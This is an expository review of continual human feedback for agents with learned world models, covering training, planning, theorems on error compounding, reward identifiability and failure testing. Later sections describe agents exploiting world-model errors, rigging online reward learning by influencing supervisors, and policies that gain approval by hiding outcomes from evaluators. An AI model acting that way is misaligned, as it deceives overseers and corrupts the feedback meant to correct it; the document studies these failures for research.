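# Continual Human Feedback for Agents with Learned World Models

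## What a learned world model is and where human feedback can enter it

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what an agent will observe next, given the agent's situation and an action. The agent, such as a robot arm, a car or a video game character, can use these predictions to compare actions before taking one. Human feedback is anything people tell or show the agent about its behaviour, such as which of two attempts was better, that a grasp failed, or how the steering wheel should have turned. Feedback is continual when it keeps changing the agent over repeated rounds or during use, rather than only once before release.

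The idea of a world model is older than the term, which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised in 2018. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the "forward models" of motor-control research, which predict the physical results of a motor command, and to Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1991 system that joined learning, planning and acting through a learned model of what actions do. The term now covers so many kinds of system that Wang and colleagues define it by function. Under their definition, a world model must predict how something in the outside world changes, and for robots it must do so under different possible actions. A policy, the rule that chooses the agent's actions, does not qualify by itself. Neither does a reward model, which scores how much people would approve of a situation but does not predict how one situation leads to another.

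Trial and error in the real world is a poor way to train a robot. It wears out equipment, can do irreversible damage, reveals collisions only after they happen, and needs a physical machine for every attempt. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey, lists these drawbacks and recommends practising in learned models to reduce them, but adds that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none.

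### Training the model

Training starts from many hours of recorded camera images and the actions the agent took between them. A typical design has three neural networks. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a short list of numbers that describes the situation. A transition model takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. A decoder turns latent states back into images. Training adjusts all three until the decoded images match the recorded ones and the predicted latent states match those the encoder produces from the images that came next. In terms of probability, training adjusts the parameters to maximize the average of log T(s′ | s, a) over the recording, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the transition model gives to the next state s′ after action a in state s.

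*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an influential version that also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. An encoder could make latent states perfectly predictable by turning every image into the same numbers, but the agent would then have no information to base its actions on. To prevent this, the decoder must still be able to rebuild the image, and the training term that makes latent states easier to predict gets a tenth of the normal weight. Training also stops penalizing the mismatch between predicted and actual latent states once it falls below a small threshold.

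Some newer designs drop the decoder, among them the models that Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, use for planning. A planner can do without pictures. A person who is supposed to comment on a prediction mostly can't, since nobody can look at a list of numbers and see that it is wrong. (A separate readout can recover part of the picture: Liu and colleagues decoded positions in a maze from latent states almost perfectly.)

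With or without a decoder, the model learns what the recording contains. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated driving, calls the situations and actions in the data the model's coverage. Logs of competent driving contain few mistakes, so they contain little about what happens after one.

### Planning with the model, or practising inside it

In model predictive control, the agent replans repeatedly as it acts. It encodes the current image, generates many candidate action sequences, runs each through the transition model, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then executes the first part of the best sequence and repeats the process with a new image. Qu and colleagues' driving system works this way, and subtracts a penalty from each sequence's total based on the predicted probability of a collision. *Back on Track* (2026) uses model predictive control alongside an existing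 robot policy. Its planner searches for actions that return the robot to a state from which the policy can finish the task.

The alternative is to train a policy on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states and actions produced entirely inside the model. DreamerV3 starts from recorded moments and rolls the model forward 16 steps under the current policy. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond those 16 steps, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to high total reward. When the agent acts, the policy chooses each action directly, without rolling the model forward. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which learned its policy without any contact with the real environment. Obtaining diamonds in the game Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions,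 and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning only from recordings.

This choice affects how soon a correction changes the agent's behavior. If the agent plans, repairing its transition model or reward model changes its next decision. A policy trained in imagination keeps the errors it learned from the old model until someone retrains it in the repaired one.

### What people can tell the agent

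*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies the feedback in them along nine dimensions. One of its running examples is a household robot that arrives with general skills and has to learn where its new owners keep things and what they would rather it left alone.

Five forms of human feedback matter most for agents with world models. A preference is a judgement of which of two short clips is better. A score is a number given to one clip or moment. In a takeover, a person takes control and acts in the agent's place. A failure label marks an attempt, or a moment in it, as having gone wrong. Language feedback can range from a short instruction, such as "keep the cup upright", to a paragraph of criticism.

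These forms of feedback carry very different amounts of information. A preference between two clips carries at most one bit. A takeover supplies an action for every moment the person is in control, but only in situations where someone chose to step in. A failure label doesn't specify what should have happened instead. A sentence can express nearly anything, but another model has to translate it into a form that training can use.

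For preferences the usual translation is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model scores every moment of both clips. Call the sums R₁ and R₂. Then

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With sums of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the first clip. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 73%, while a difference of 3 gives 95%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's actual choice. With a 73% forecast, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if they picked the second. Training adjusts the two sums to reduce this penalty. Because the formula never gives either answer a probability of zero, one careless click does not ruin the reward model. What "better" means depends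 on the question the person was asked, not on the formula.

### Four components that feedback can change

Suppose a car learning to lap a track drifts onto the grass in a fast bend and slides. A person watching can see the slide, but it could have any of several causes.

The transition model may wrongly predict that tyres grip grass as well as tarmac, which makes a line across the verge look harmless. Evidence about grass can correct the model. This could be recordings of real slides or, as *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes, people's judgements of which predicted clip is more realistic. The corrected model predicts the slide, and the planner avoids the grass because sliding loses time.

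The fault can also lie in the reward model while the predictions are correct. The agent predicts that the car will slide on the grass, but the reward counts only progress along the track, and the short cut gains more than the slide loses. Training the reward model on human preferences for clips in which the car stays on the tarmac would lower the reward for driving on the grass without changing the predictions.

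If both are sound, the policy may have had too little practice at this bend. A person takes over and steers through it, and training then makes the policy imitate the recorded steering.

Finally, one can leave the driving unchanged and add a runtime monitor. The monitor learns from labelled failures to recognize moments that tend to precede a slide, and it calls a person when it detects such a moment. A safety filter goes further and replaces the steering command.

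Feedback aimed at the wrong component can appear to work. If the transition model wrongly predicts full grip on grass, penalising grass in the reward model will stop the car drifting onto the verge. But when a stalled car blocks the tarmac and the grass is the only way round, the planner will still cross it at full speed. Takeovers can hide the fault in the same way, because they correct the policy at one bend without correcting the transition model's predictions about grass. The wording of a question can also lead people to reward the error. A viewer asked which clip shows the better lap may well choose one in which the car crosses the grass impossibly fast. Few systems try to locate a fault before correcting it. Qu and colleagues mention one, AdaWM, which checks whether a drop in driving performance comes from the policy or the transition model and updates mainly the part responsible.

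### Model exploitation

An agent that optimises against a learned world model tends to seek out errors where the model predicts rewards that the agent would not receive in reality. This tendency is called model exploitation, and an agent that learns from reality does not have it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when their true ranking is the reverse.

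Selection alone can make a planner favor plans that its model overrates. Suppose all the candidate plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically one point. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favorable error. If it compares 10 plans, the chosen plan will on average look about 1.5 points better than it is. If it compares 1,000, the overestimate grows to about 3.2 points, but the chosen plan is no better.

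Liu and colleagues measured this in a simulated maze. They froze a world model, let a planner refine its actions step by step, and at 720 moments executed the refined actions in the simulator to see how close they came to the goal. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of refinement, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, so the last 80 steps brought no net improvement. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between predicted and true error grew from 8.6 to 16.7. They explain that predicted error equals true error minus the model's optimism, so a planner can lower it either by improving the plan or by increasing the optimism. Once the easy improvements are gone, only the second way remains. In a related test, the model picked the best of eight plans produced by long searches 12.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When it chose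 among eight recorded action sequences instead, it picked the best one 27.0% of the time.

Planning further ahead also compounds the model's errors, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a rule of thumb. Let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rule limits the worst mistaken ranking to about 100δ in total reward for an effective horizon of 10 steps, and about 10,000δ for 100 steps. If δ is one in a thousand, that is 0.1 points out of a possible 10 at 10 steps, and 10 out of a possible 100 at 100 steps. These are upper limits, and the true damage may be far smaller.

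Some planners largely avoid exploiting their model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright, and found little difference, probably because the method looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. *Back on Track* limits exploitation by keeping its candidates close to the action the existing policy would take. These methods reduce the harm a wrong model can do, but they don't correct the model. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a world model predicted that a simulated gripper would carry off a cube it had missed, an error that no improvement in the search could have fixed. Further training on the planner's own failed attempts raised success on the harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% with this world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. No people took part in this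 training, but the results suggest how much there is to gain if people can point out such errors.

### Feedback once, in rounds, or during use

In the simplest arrangement, developers collect all human feedback first, then train and release the agent. But training changes the agent, which then reaches new situations that the earlier feedback doesn't cover. Collecting feedback in rounds addresses this problem. ReQueST, an earlier method that *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) treats as its closest relative, generates clips inside a world model, asks people about them, retrains the reward model, and uses the improved reward model to generate the next clips. People therefore keep commenting on the current agent's mistakes.

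Online feedback changes the agent while it is in use. It corrects faults fastest but leaves the least time to test a correction before the agent acts on it. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains further on new data. To limit forgetting, Qu and colleagues mix old recordings into every update. They also have the planner use slowly updated copies of the reward and collision predictors so that its objective does not change abruptly.

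Their system also shows that an agent can learn continually without continual human feedback. While driving, it updates its predictions of motion, reward and collision from recorded outcomes, without a teacher. Its prior over sensible actions and its estimate of long-run value do need a teacher, and they stay fixed after the offline stage. The "expert" that labelled the data in the main driving simulator was another trained program rather than a person.

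### The field in late 2026

World models used to be small and made for one task, but many current ones are developed from video generators. *World models* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from modules inside reinforcement-learning systems to shared infrastructure for robots and self-driving cars. For robots, the prominent design is the world action model, which generates actions and predictions of future video together. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the vision-language-action model, which goes straight from images and an instruction to actions without predicting their effects. Companies known for image and video generation now release world action models with publicly downloadable weights, including Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), which has seven billion parameters, and Runway's *Praxis-1*.

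A predicted video can look convincing and still be of little use if it doesn't follow the actions the model was given. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, started from a five-billion-parameter video model, trained it further on about 14,600 hours of video of robots and people handling things, and added a part that generates actions. They then tested whether a predictor built on this foundation follows the actions it receives. The test was to match an action sequence to its outcome among 16 outcomes that all began from the same state. A predictor trained only on demonstrations got 21.1% right, against about 6% for guessing. Training on what happens after other actions from the same state raised this to 71.3%. Demonstrations show what a competent operator did, and a model can learn to continue such videos plausibly while making little use of the action.

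These designs also make the transition model and policy harder to separate. When the two share a network, a correction meant to change the robot's actions can also change the model's predictions. Dreamer 4 avoids this in its last phase of training by freezing the shared network and updating only the small policy and value networks attached to it.

### Better, safer to train, safer to use

Studies of feedback often fail to distinguish three claims that each need their own evidence: that the agent does its task better, that it causes less harm while learning, and that it causes less harm in use.

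Task performance is the easiest outcome to show, and nearly every study reports it as a success rate or total reward. Harm during learning is measured by counting collisions, breakages and near misses during data collection, including those a person prevented by taking the controls. World models can reduce this harm, and Hafner and colleagues motivate Dreamer 4 partly by the danger of running a partially trained robot. An agent that learns only from recordings does no new damage during training. But its policy has never been corrected by acting in the real world, so the risk of model exploitation can still be high after deployment.

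Qu and colleagues address performance, harm while learning and harm in use, which is unusual. Their system completes 95% of the route on average in one simulator. It learns from crashes staged in simulation, not on roads. Online updates of its reward and collision predictors make every type of collision rarer, which suggests less harm in use, as far as a simulator can show it.

Harm in use is the hardest to establish because the events that matter are rare. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped beneath it because its model of the situation did not include her. The model was wrong more than it was exploited, and nobody could have predicted the failure from an average success rate. Robot trials commonly consist of a few dozen attempts, and even fifty attempts without a serious failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a failure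 rate of nearly 6%.

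## What theorems say about correcting a learned model

Trials are expensive and serious failures are rare, so it helps to know in advance how much a correction can achieve. Theorems give part of the answer by bounding how far the agent's total reward can fall short if a component's error is below some level and the data cover certain situations. These conditions usually deserve more attention than the conclusions, and several of the theorems predate today's world models.

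### How a small prediction error grows

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It compares the total reward that a policy would collect in reality with the total that the model predicts for it. Suppose the model gets rewards right, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. In every state, add up the differences between the model's probabilities for the next state and the real ones, and let ε be the largest such sum. Each step into the future counts for less by a factor γ, so the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ): 10 steps if γ is 0.9, and 100 steps if it is 0.99. Then, in the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give,

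|real value − predicted value| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer task has more chances for error, and each error can spoil more of the rewards that follow it. With ε at 0.02, the bound allows a loss of 0.9 out of 10 possible points over 10 steps. Over 100 steps it allows a loss of 99 out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr show that the last figure is much too pessimistic. The usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even for rollouts that have already gone wrong. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap remains after each step, so at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. The new bound is 0.83 points for the 10-step horizon and about 50 for the 100-step one. No proof can improve on it without further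 assumptions, because they construct a case that reaches it exactly. In that case, the real agent stays forever in a state that gives one point per step, while in the model it has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state that gives nothing.

If a learned model has a 1% chance of a serious misprediction at each step, the probability that a 50-step imagined rollout contains none is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. At the same error rate, the probability is 85% for DreamerV3's 16-step rollouts and only 37% for 100-step rollouts. To raise it to 95% for 50-step rollouts, developers would have to cut the error rate to 0.1% per step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this compounding of errors as the reason some methods keep their rollouts below 10 steps. These percentages describe typical rollouts, not the ones a planner chooses when it exploits errors in its model.

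For a planner, the relevant loss is the difference in real return between the policy that is best in the model and the one that is best in reality. Lobel and Parr note that this loss is at most twice the lemma's bound, since the model's estimate may be too high for the first policy and too low for the second.

Nobody can measure ε, because it is a worst case over all states. The survey describes a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the recorded data, plus a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. This term matters when correcting an agent, because a correction that changes the policy also moves it away from the recordings on which the model was accurate. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements have to come from changing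 what the model is trained to get right, rather than from better proofs.

### An expert who labels the learner's own mistakes

Researchers who train policies to imitate experts met the same difficulty earlier. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records what an expert does and trains a policy to choose the same action in the same state. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow, and it may then keep making mistakes until the task ends. If the loss at each of T steps is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. For 50 steps and a 1% error rate, that is 25 out of a possible 50.

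Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The learner then runs this policy, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labels to the existing dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the expert can also choose some of the actions, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

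The benefit comes from measuring errors in the states the policy itself reaches. If a policy errs with probability ε in those states, it loses at most uTε points more than the expert over T steps, where u is the most points a single wrong action can lose if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a step or two, u might be 2, and the 25 points in the example fall to 1. If a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate in the states it reaches if some policy in the class being trained can imitate the expert well on all the data collected.

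The guarantee covers the policy at the end of training. Until then, the learner acts and makes mistakes while the expert annotates. Letting the expert take over is safer, but the expert's actions then determine which states come next, so the dataset contains fewer of the states the learner would reach on its own.

The contrast between T² and T was the standard theoretical argument for interactive correction for more than a decade. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that much of the gap came from how earlier work trained and analysed the clone. They penalise the clone by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. Summed over a demonstration, this is the negative log probability of the expert's whole sequence of choices, so a good fit limits how often the clone leaves the expert's path. If the expert always acts the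 same way in the same state, and the policy class includes the expert's policy, the clone's shortfall grows only in proportion to the horizon, and no interactive method can do better without further assumptions. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones' shortfall, adjusted for task length, did not grow as tasks got longer.

This weakens the case for DAgger but doesn't refute it. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, and suggest that current assumptions are too coarse to explain why. Their experts were also trained programs, whose policies a neural network can plausibly reproduce. The theorem doesn't cover a person who steers by something the robot's camera doesn't show.

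### The same idea for transition models

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) extends DAgger to transition models. Each label is the state that actually followed, so no expert has to provide it.

Ross and Bagnell first analyze what happens when developers collect data once, fit a model and plan with it. Their bound on how badly the resulting policy can do depends on a mismatch factor. To find a policy's factor, one divides how often the policy visits each state-action pair by how often that pair appears in the data, and takes the largest ratio. If a driving policy spends 10% of its time in a certain bend and 2% of the data come from there, the factor is at least 5. The bound includes the factor for the good policy one hopes to match, which is unavoidable. It also includes the factor for the policy the planner chooses, which is unknown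 beforehand and can be arbitrarily large. Ross and Bagnell expect the worst case to be common, because planners exploit the model's errors where data are sparse.

Their algorithm fits a first model and plans a policy with it. In each following round, half the new data come from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations, and half from running the current policy in the real system. All data from all rounds go into fitting the next model, and the planner produces the next policy from that. At the end, developers pick the best policy of the series. For any rival policy π′, the guarantee is

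cost of the best learned policy ≤ cost of π′ + planning error + c(π′) · H · (model error + regret)

The factor c(π′) is the mismatch between π′ and the exploration data, and H is γ/(1 − γ)² if costs lie between 0 and 1. The model error is the error of the best single model in the class on all the data collected. The regret is how much worse the sequence of fitted models did than that single model, and it shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate. There is no longer a mismatch factor for the planner's own choice, because the data now include the states the planner visits.

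This guarantee depends on several assumptions. The exploration data must cover what a good policy does. Some model in the class must predict all the collected data well, although the real system need not belong to the class, which is what "agnostic" means in the title. If no model does, the method can fail, but developers can tell from the persistent error that they need a richer class. The planner must also know the true cost function and solve its planning problem well. Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee can be weak over long horizons. With a mismatch factor of 5 and a model error of 0.001, the model's share of the loss is 0.45 points out of 10 for the 10-step horizon, but almost 50 out of 100 for the 100-step one.

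Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, which had to hover and then circle with its nose pointing inwards. The algorithm beat the collect-once method with every source of exploration they tried. At hovering, it also eventually beat the expert, a controller computed from the simulator's true equations. An earlier method that used the expert only in the first round improved a little and then stalled. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert demonstrations in later rounds. As the learner's own data accumulate, the fitted model can become less accurate on the small share that came from the expert.

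This is a theoretical argument for keeping human demonstrations in every round, although a large stock of early ones, weighted to keep its half share, might work just as well. The argument doesn't extend directly to people's judgements of predicted clips, because those judgements, unlike recorded outcomes, can be wrong. The algorithm also learns which plans are bad by carrying them out, so on a real helicopter some rounds would end in a crash.

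### What preferences leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much unlimited data of several kinds, including human comparisons, can reveal about a reward function. If people choose between clips with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for every transition that can occur. If people compare only whole episodes from the usual starting points, the comparisons also cannot rule out a bonus for entering a state that is taken back on leaving it, but such a bonus never changes which policy is best.

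In both cases, the rewards for impossible transitions remain undetermined. This matters because a planner works inside a world model, and a faulty world model can predict impossible events, such as a car passing through a barrier. Comparisons of real clips don't constrain the reward for these events, so the reward model's output for them depends on incidental details of training. Methods that collect feedback on imagined clips, such as ReQueST, at least show people some of these predictions.

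The result relies on people making mistakes, because how often they pick the worse clip shows how much worse it is. Someone who always picks the better clip reveals only the order. When outcomes are uncertain, the order alone is not enough to determine which behavior is better. For example, if a fast lap is worth 10 points, a slow lap 8 and a crash 0, fast driving that crashes 1% of the time averages 9.9 points and beats slow driving. If a crash is instead worth −1,000, the order of the three outcomes is the same, but the same fast driving averages −0.1 and slow driving wins.

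The formula predicts that people will prefer the crash to the slow lap about once in 3,000 comparisons in the first case and never in the second, so a few hundred answers would most likely look identical in both cases. Comparisons are therefore a poor way to measure how bad a disaster is, which is the information a cautious planner most needs.

Demonstrations can constrain an inferred reward even less. Skalse and colleagues consider demonstrators who favour better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, and rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. If someone learns a reward from such demonstrations in one environment and uses it in another, the expected reward can take any value for actions whose effects differ between the two. This is a problem for anyone who collects demonstrations in a simulator and deploys a robot elsewhere.

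### Data must cover what the planner will choose

Real datasets are finite, so it matters which clips people compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. The standard fitting method finds the right weights in the directions that the comparisons cover, but acting on the fitted reward can still fail. They construct a problem with four options in which a policy that picks the option with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. As in model exploitation, the policy picks overrated options, but here they are the ones that few comparisons include.

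The remedy, called pessimism, is to consider all the reward functions that fit the answers reasonably well, score each policy by the least favourable of them, and choose the policy with the best score. In the same four-option problem, the loss then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many answers halve it. In general, the comparisons must cover the behaviour of a good policy, but not of every policy. Ross and Bagnell reach a similar guarantee by collecting data wherever the planner goes, instead of keeping the planner where there is already data, as Zhu and colleagues do.

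With neural networks, nobody can compute the full set of plausible rewards, so developers use substitutes, such as a penalty for straying from the original policy. Zhu and colleagues offer their theorem as a rationale for these substitutes. They also suggest that, when feedback is collected in rounds, developers ask people to compare pairs that differ in the ways earlier comparisons covered least.

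Repairing the transition model can also expose gaps in the reward model's coverage. The planner may now choose a route it used to avoid, and the reward model may not have been trained on any comparison that involves this route.

### When the agent can steer what it learns

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent cannot affect what the person tells it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so loses it a point under either goal.

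Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it expects to learn. They trained agents on a small grid with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. This left it undecided between the two goals, and it went for the money, which it valued at 4.9 points. Judged by the parents' actual wishes, it earned −0.1, while an agent that could not influence the answer earned 0.9.

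Removing the agent's power over the expected outcome is not enough to prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its side loses. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

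The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the answers only reveal facts about the world that the agent's actions don't change. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the two are equivalent in expectation if the set of possible worlds is large enough. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what would have happened otherwise. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write down in an hour can write it down itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note doesn't change that reward.

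Rigging is hard to prevent when feedback is continual. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing this requires deciding in advance what counts as asking, who counts as a supervisor and what happens by default.

How much the warning applies depends on the agent's design. The argument concerns an agent that evaluates plans using the reward function it will have at the end, and that can predict how its actions will change that function. DreamerV3 and the usual predictive planners score imagined rollouts with their current reward predictor, so a plan doesn't score higher for changing the supervisor's later feedback. The danger is greater if the world model also predicts the supervisor's scores and the agent trains to maximise them, because a plan can then score higher by influencing the supervisor.

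### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Feedback can go wrong even when nobody can influence the supervisor's wishes. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse people who compare behaviour they can only partly see. In their model, a person watching a clip forms a belief about what happened and judges the clip by its expected value under that belief. Standard training treats the judgement as if the person had seen everything, so the reward model learns how good the behaviour looks to that person, which can differ from how good it is.

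A robot has to put a cup on a shelf. It can put the cup down slightly crooked in full view, which is worth 5 points, or reach behind a box, where the camera can't see. In the second case, the viewer sees the gripper come back empty and thinks there is an 80% chance that the cup is in place, worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that it broke, worth −10. The expected value is 6, so the viewer prefers the second clip, and training on that preference favours reaching behind the box even if the cup breaks there every time.

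Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better than the truly best one because people overestimate it more. They also define overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, as a robot would if it stopped to hold every object up to the camera. They prove that when each situation always produces the same view, any suboptimal policy that training on such feedback prefers must show at least one of the two faults. The proof doesn't require any intention to deceive. They also cite an early robotics case in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand.

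Lang and colleagues show that even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs and unlimited comparisons may not be enough to identify the reward. If two outcomes always look the same, the evaluator's answers reveal only an average of the outcomes' values, so very different rewards fit the answers equally well. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, the standard method never found the best policy. The method that allowed for the evaluator's limited view found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

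Showing people more of what the agent did helps more reliably than improving what is inferred from their feedback. Lang and colleagues mention combining many partial views that are easy to collect with a few complete ones that take more effort, or letting people question the agent about what they couldn't see. A world model may be able to draw the scene from another angle, but the picture could be wrong because the model itself may be at fault.

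### What twenty trials without a failure show

Testers can also ignore the agent's components and count its failures. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, do this for policies that a customer can run but not inspect. They use a method that Clopper and Pearson devised, which finds the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with the results. When N trials produce no failures, the calculation is short. An agent with failure rate p gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

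p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 20 trials this limit is 13.9%, so a robot that has just succeeded 20 times in a row may still fail about one time in seven. With one failure in the 20, the limit rises to about 22%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. Other methods give slightly different figures. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which trained robot policies in ten runs per task, lists the two-sided intervals for every possible score, and ten successes out of ten still allow a true success rate as low as 72%. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) derives a bound that is always tighter than Clopper and Pearson's, noticeably so for small samples. Still, 20 trials reveal little about rare failures under any method, since a robot that fails once in a hundred attempts will succeed in all 20 trials 82% of the time.

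The trials must also be independent and drawn from the conditions one cares about. Twenty grasps of the same cup in the same place would provide much weaker evidence. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a new random state before each trial. They also count an episode as a failure if the agent doesn't finish the task, because an agent could otherwise avoid every safety violation by stopping immediately.

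The bound applies to one fixed policy, but with continual feedback, each correction produces a new one. Successes from before a correction are evidence about the new policy only if we assume the correction did no harm, which is often what the test was meant to establish.

### Average value and rare harm

The guarantees for corrected models and rewards concern average value, which can hide rare disasters. If each step earns at most one point and the horizon is 100 steps, a policy within one point of the best looks excellent, but it could still lose all its reward in 1% of episodes. Accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose a pedestrian walks into the road once every 1,000 steps, and the model assigns this zero probability. If its other predictions are right, its ε is only 0.002, a tenth of the value in the first example above.

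Giving disasters a large negative reward makes the average reward sensitive to them, but also much harder to measure. GS and colleagues bound the average with a margin equal to the range of possible totals times √(ln(1/δ) / 2N), where N is the number of trials and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If a lap is worth 10 points and a crash −1,000, the margin after 20 perfect laps is 276 points, so the guaranteed average is −266. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1.5 million laps.

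Counting crashes takes far less testing. After about 3,000 laps without a crash, we can put an upper bound of one in a thousand on the crash rate, and of about one point per lap on the average loss from crashes. The bound on loss assumes that a crash scores −1,000, a value that would be hard to infer from people's comparisons of clips. It also covers only the harms that someone thought to count, in conditions like those of the test.

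## Experiments with computer-generated labels

The guarantees for learning from preferences assume that people's answers follow a known formula. Many experiments make a similar assumption by replacing the person with a program. In a simulator, the program can look up a clip's true reward or compute what would have happened next, while the agent receives only the program's answers.

### Why researchers use a program, and how people differ from it

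One reason to generate labels with a program is that people label slowly. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, a person took about seven seconds to compare two short clips. At that rate, a million comparisons, the number in one experiment below, would take almost 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A program also lets researchers repeat an experiment from several random starting points and check whether a failure comes from the method or the labels. More careful labelling won't fix a method that fails when every label is correct.

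Researchers can also program mistakes into the labels. *RIME* (2024) lists the usual "scripted teachers". The simplest, called the oracle, always picks the clip with the higher total reward. Others declare a tie when the totals are close, skip pairs where both clips score poorly, give more weight to the end of a clip, or flip a fixed share of answers at random. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark built around such teachers, found that existing methods often performed poorly when labels were wrong.

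Human labels differ from the oracle's by more than random flips. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared a scripted teacher with human labellers, who were the researchers themselves, and found that they often disagreed. The scripted teacher added up rewards and did not account for context that the people noticed, such as which way an agent was heading. On some easy tasks, older methods did better with scripted labels than with human ones, so a test with scripted labels can overstate how well a method works with human labels. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of comparisons on two tasks in which a simulated hand handles a pen, compared with the 50% expected from random labels.

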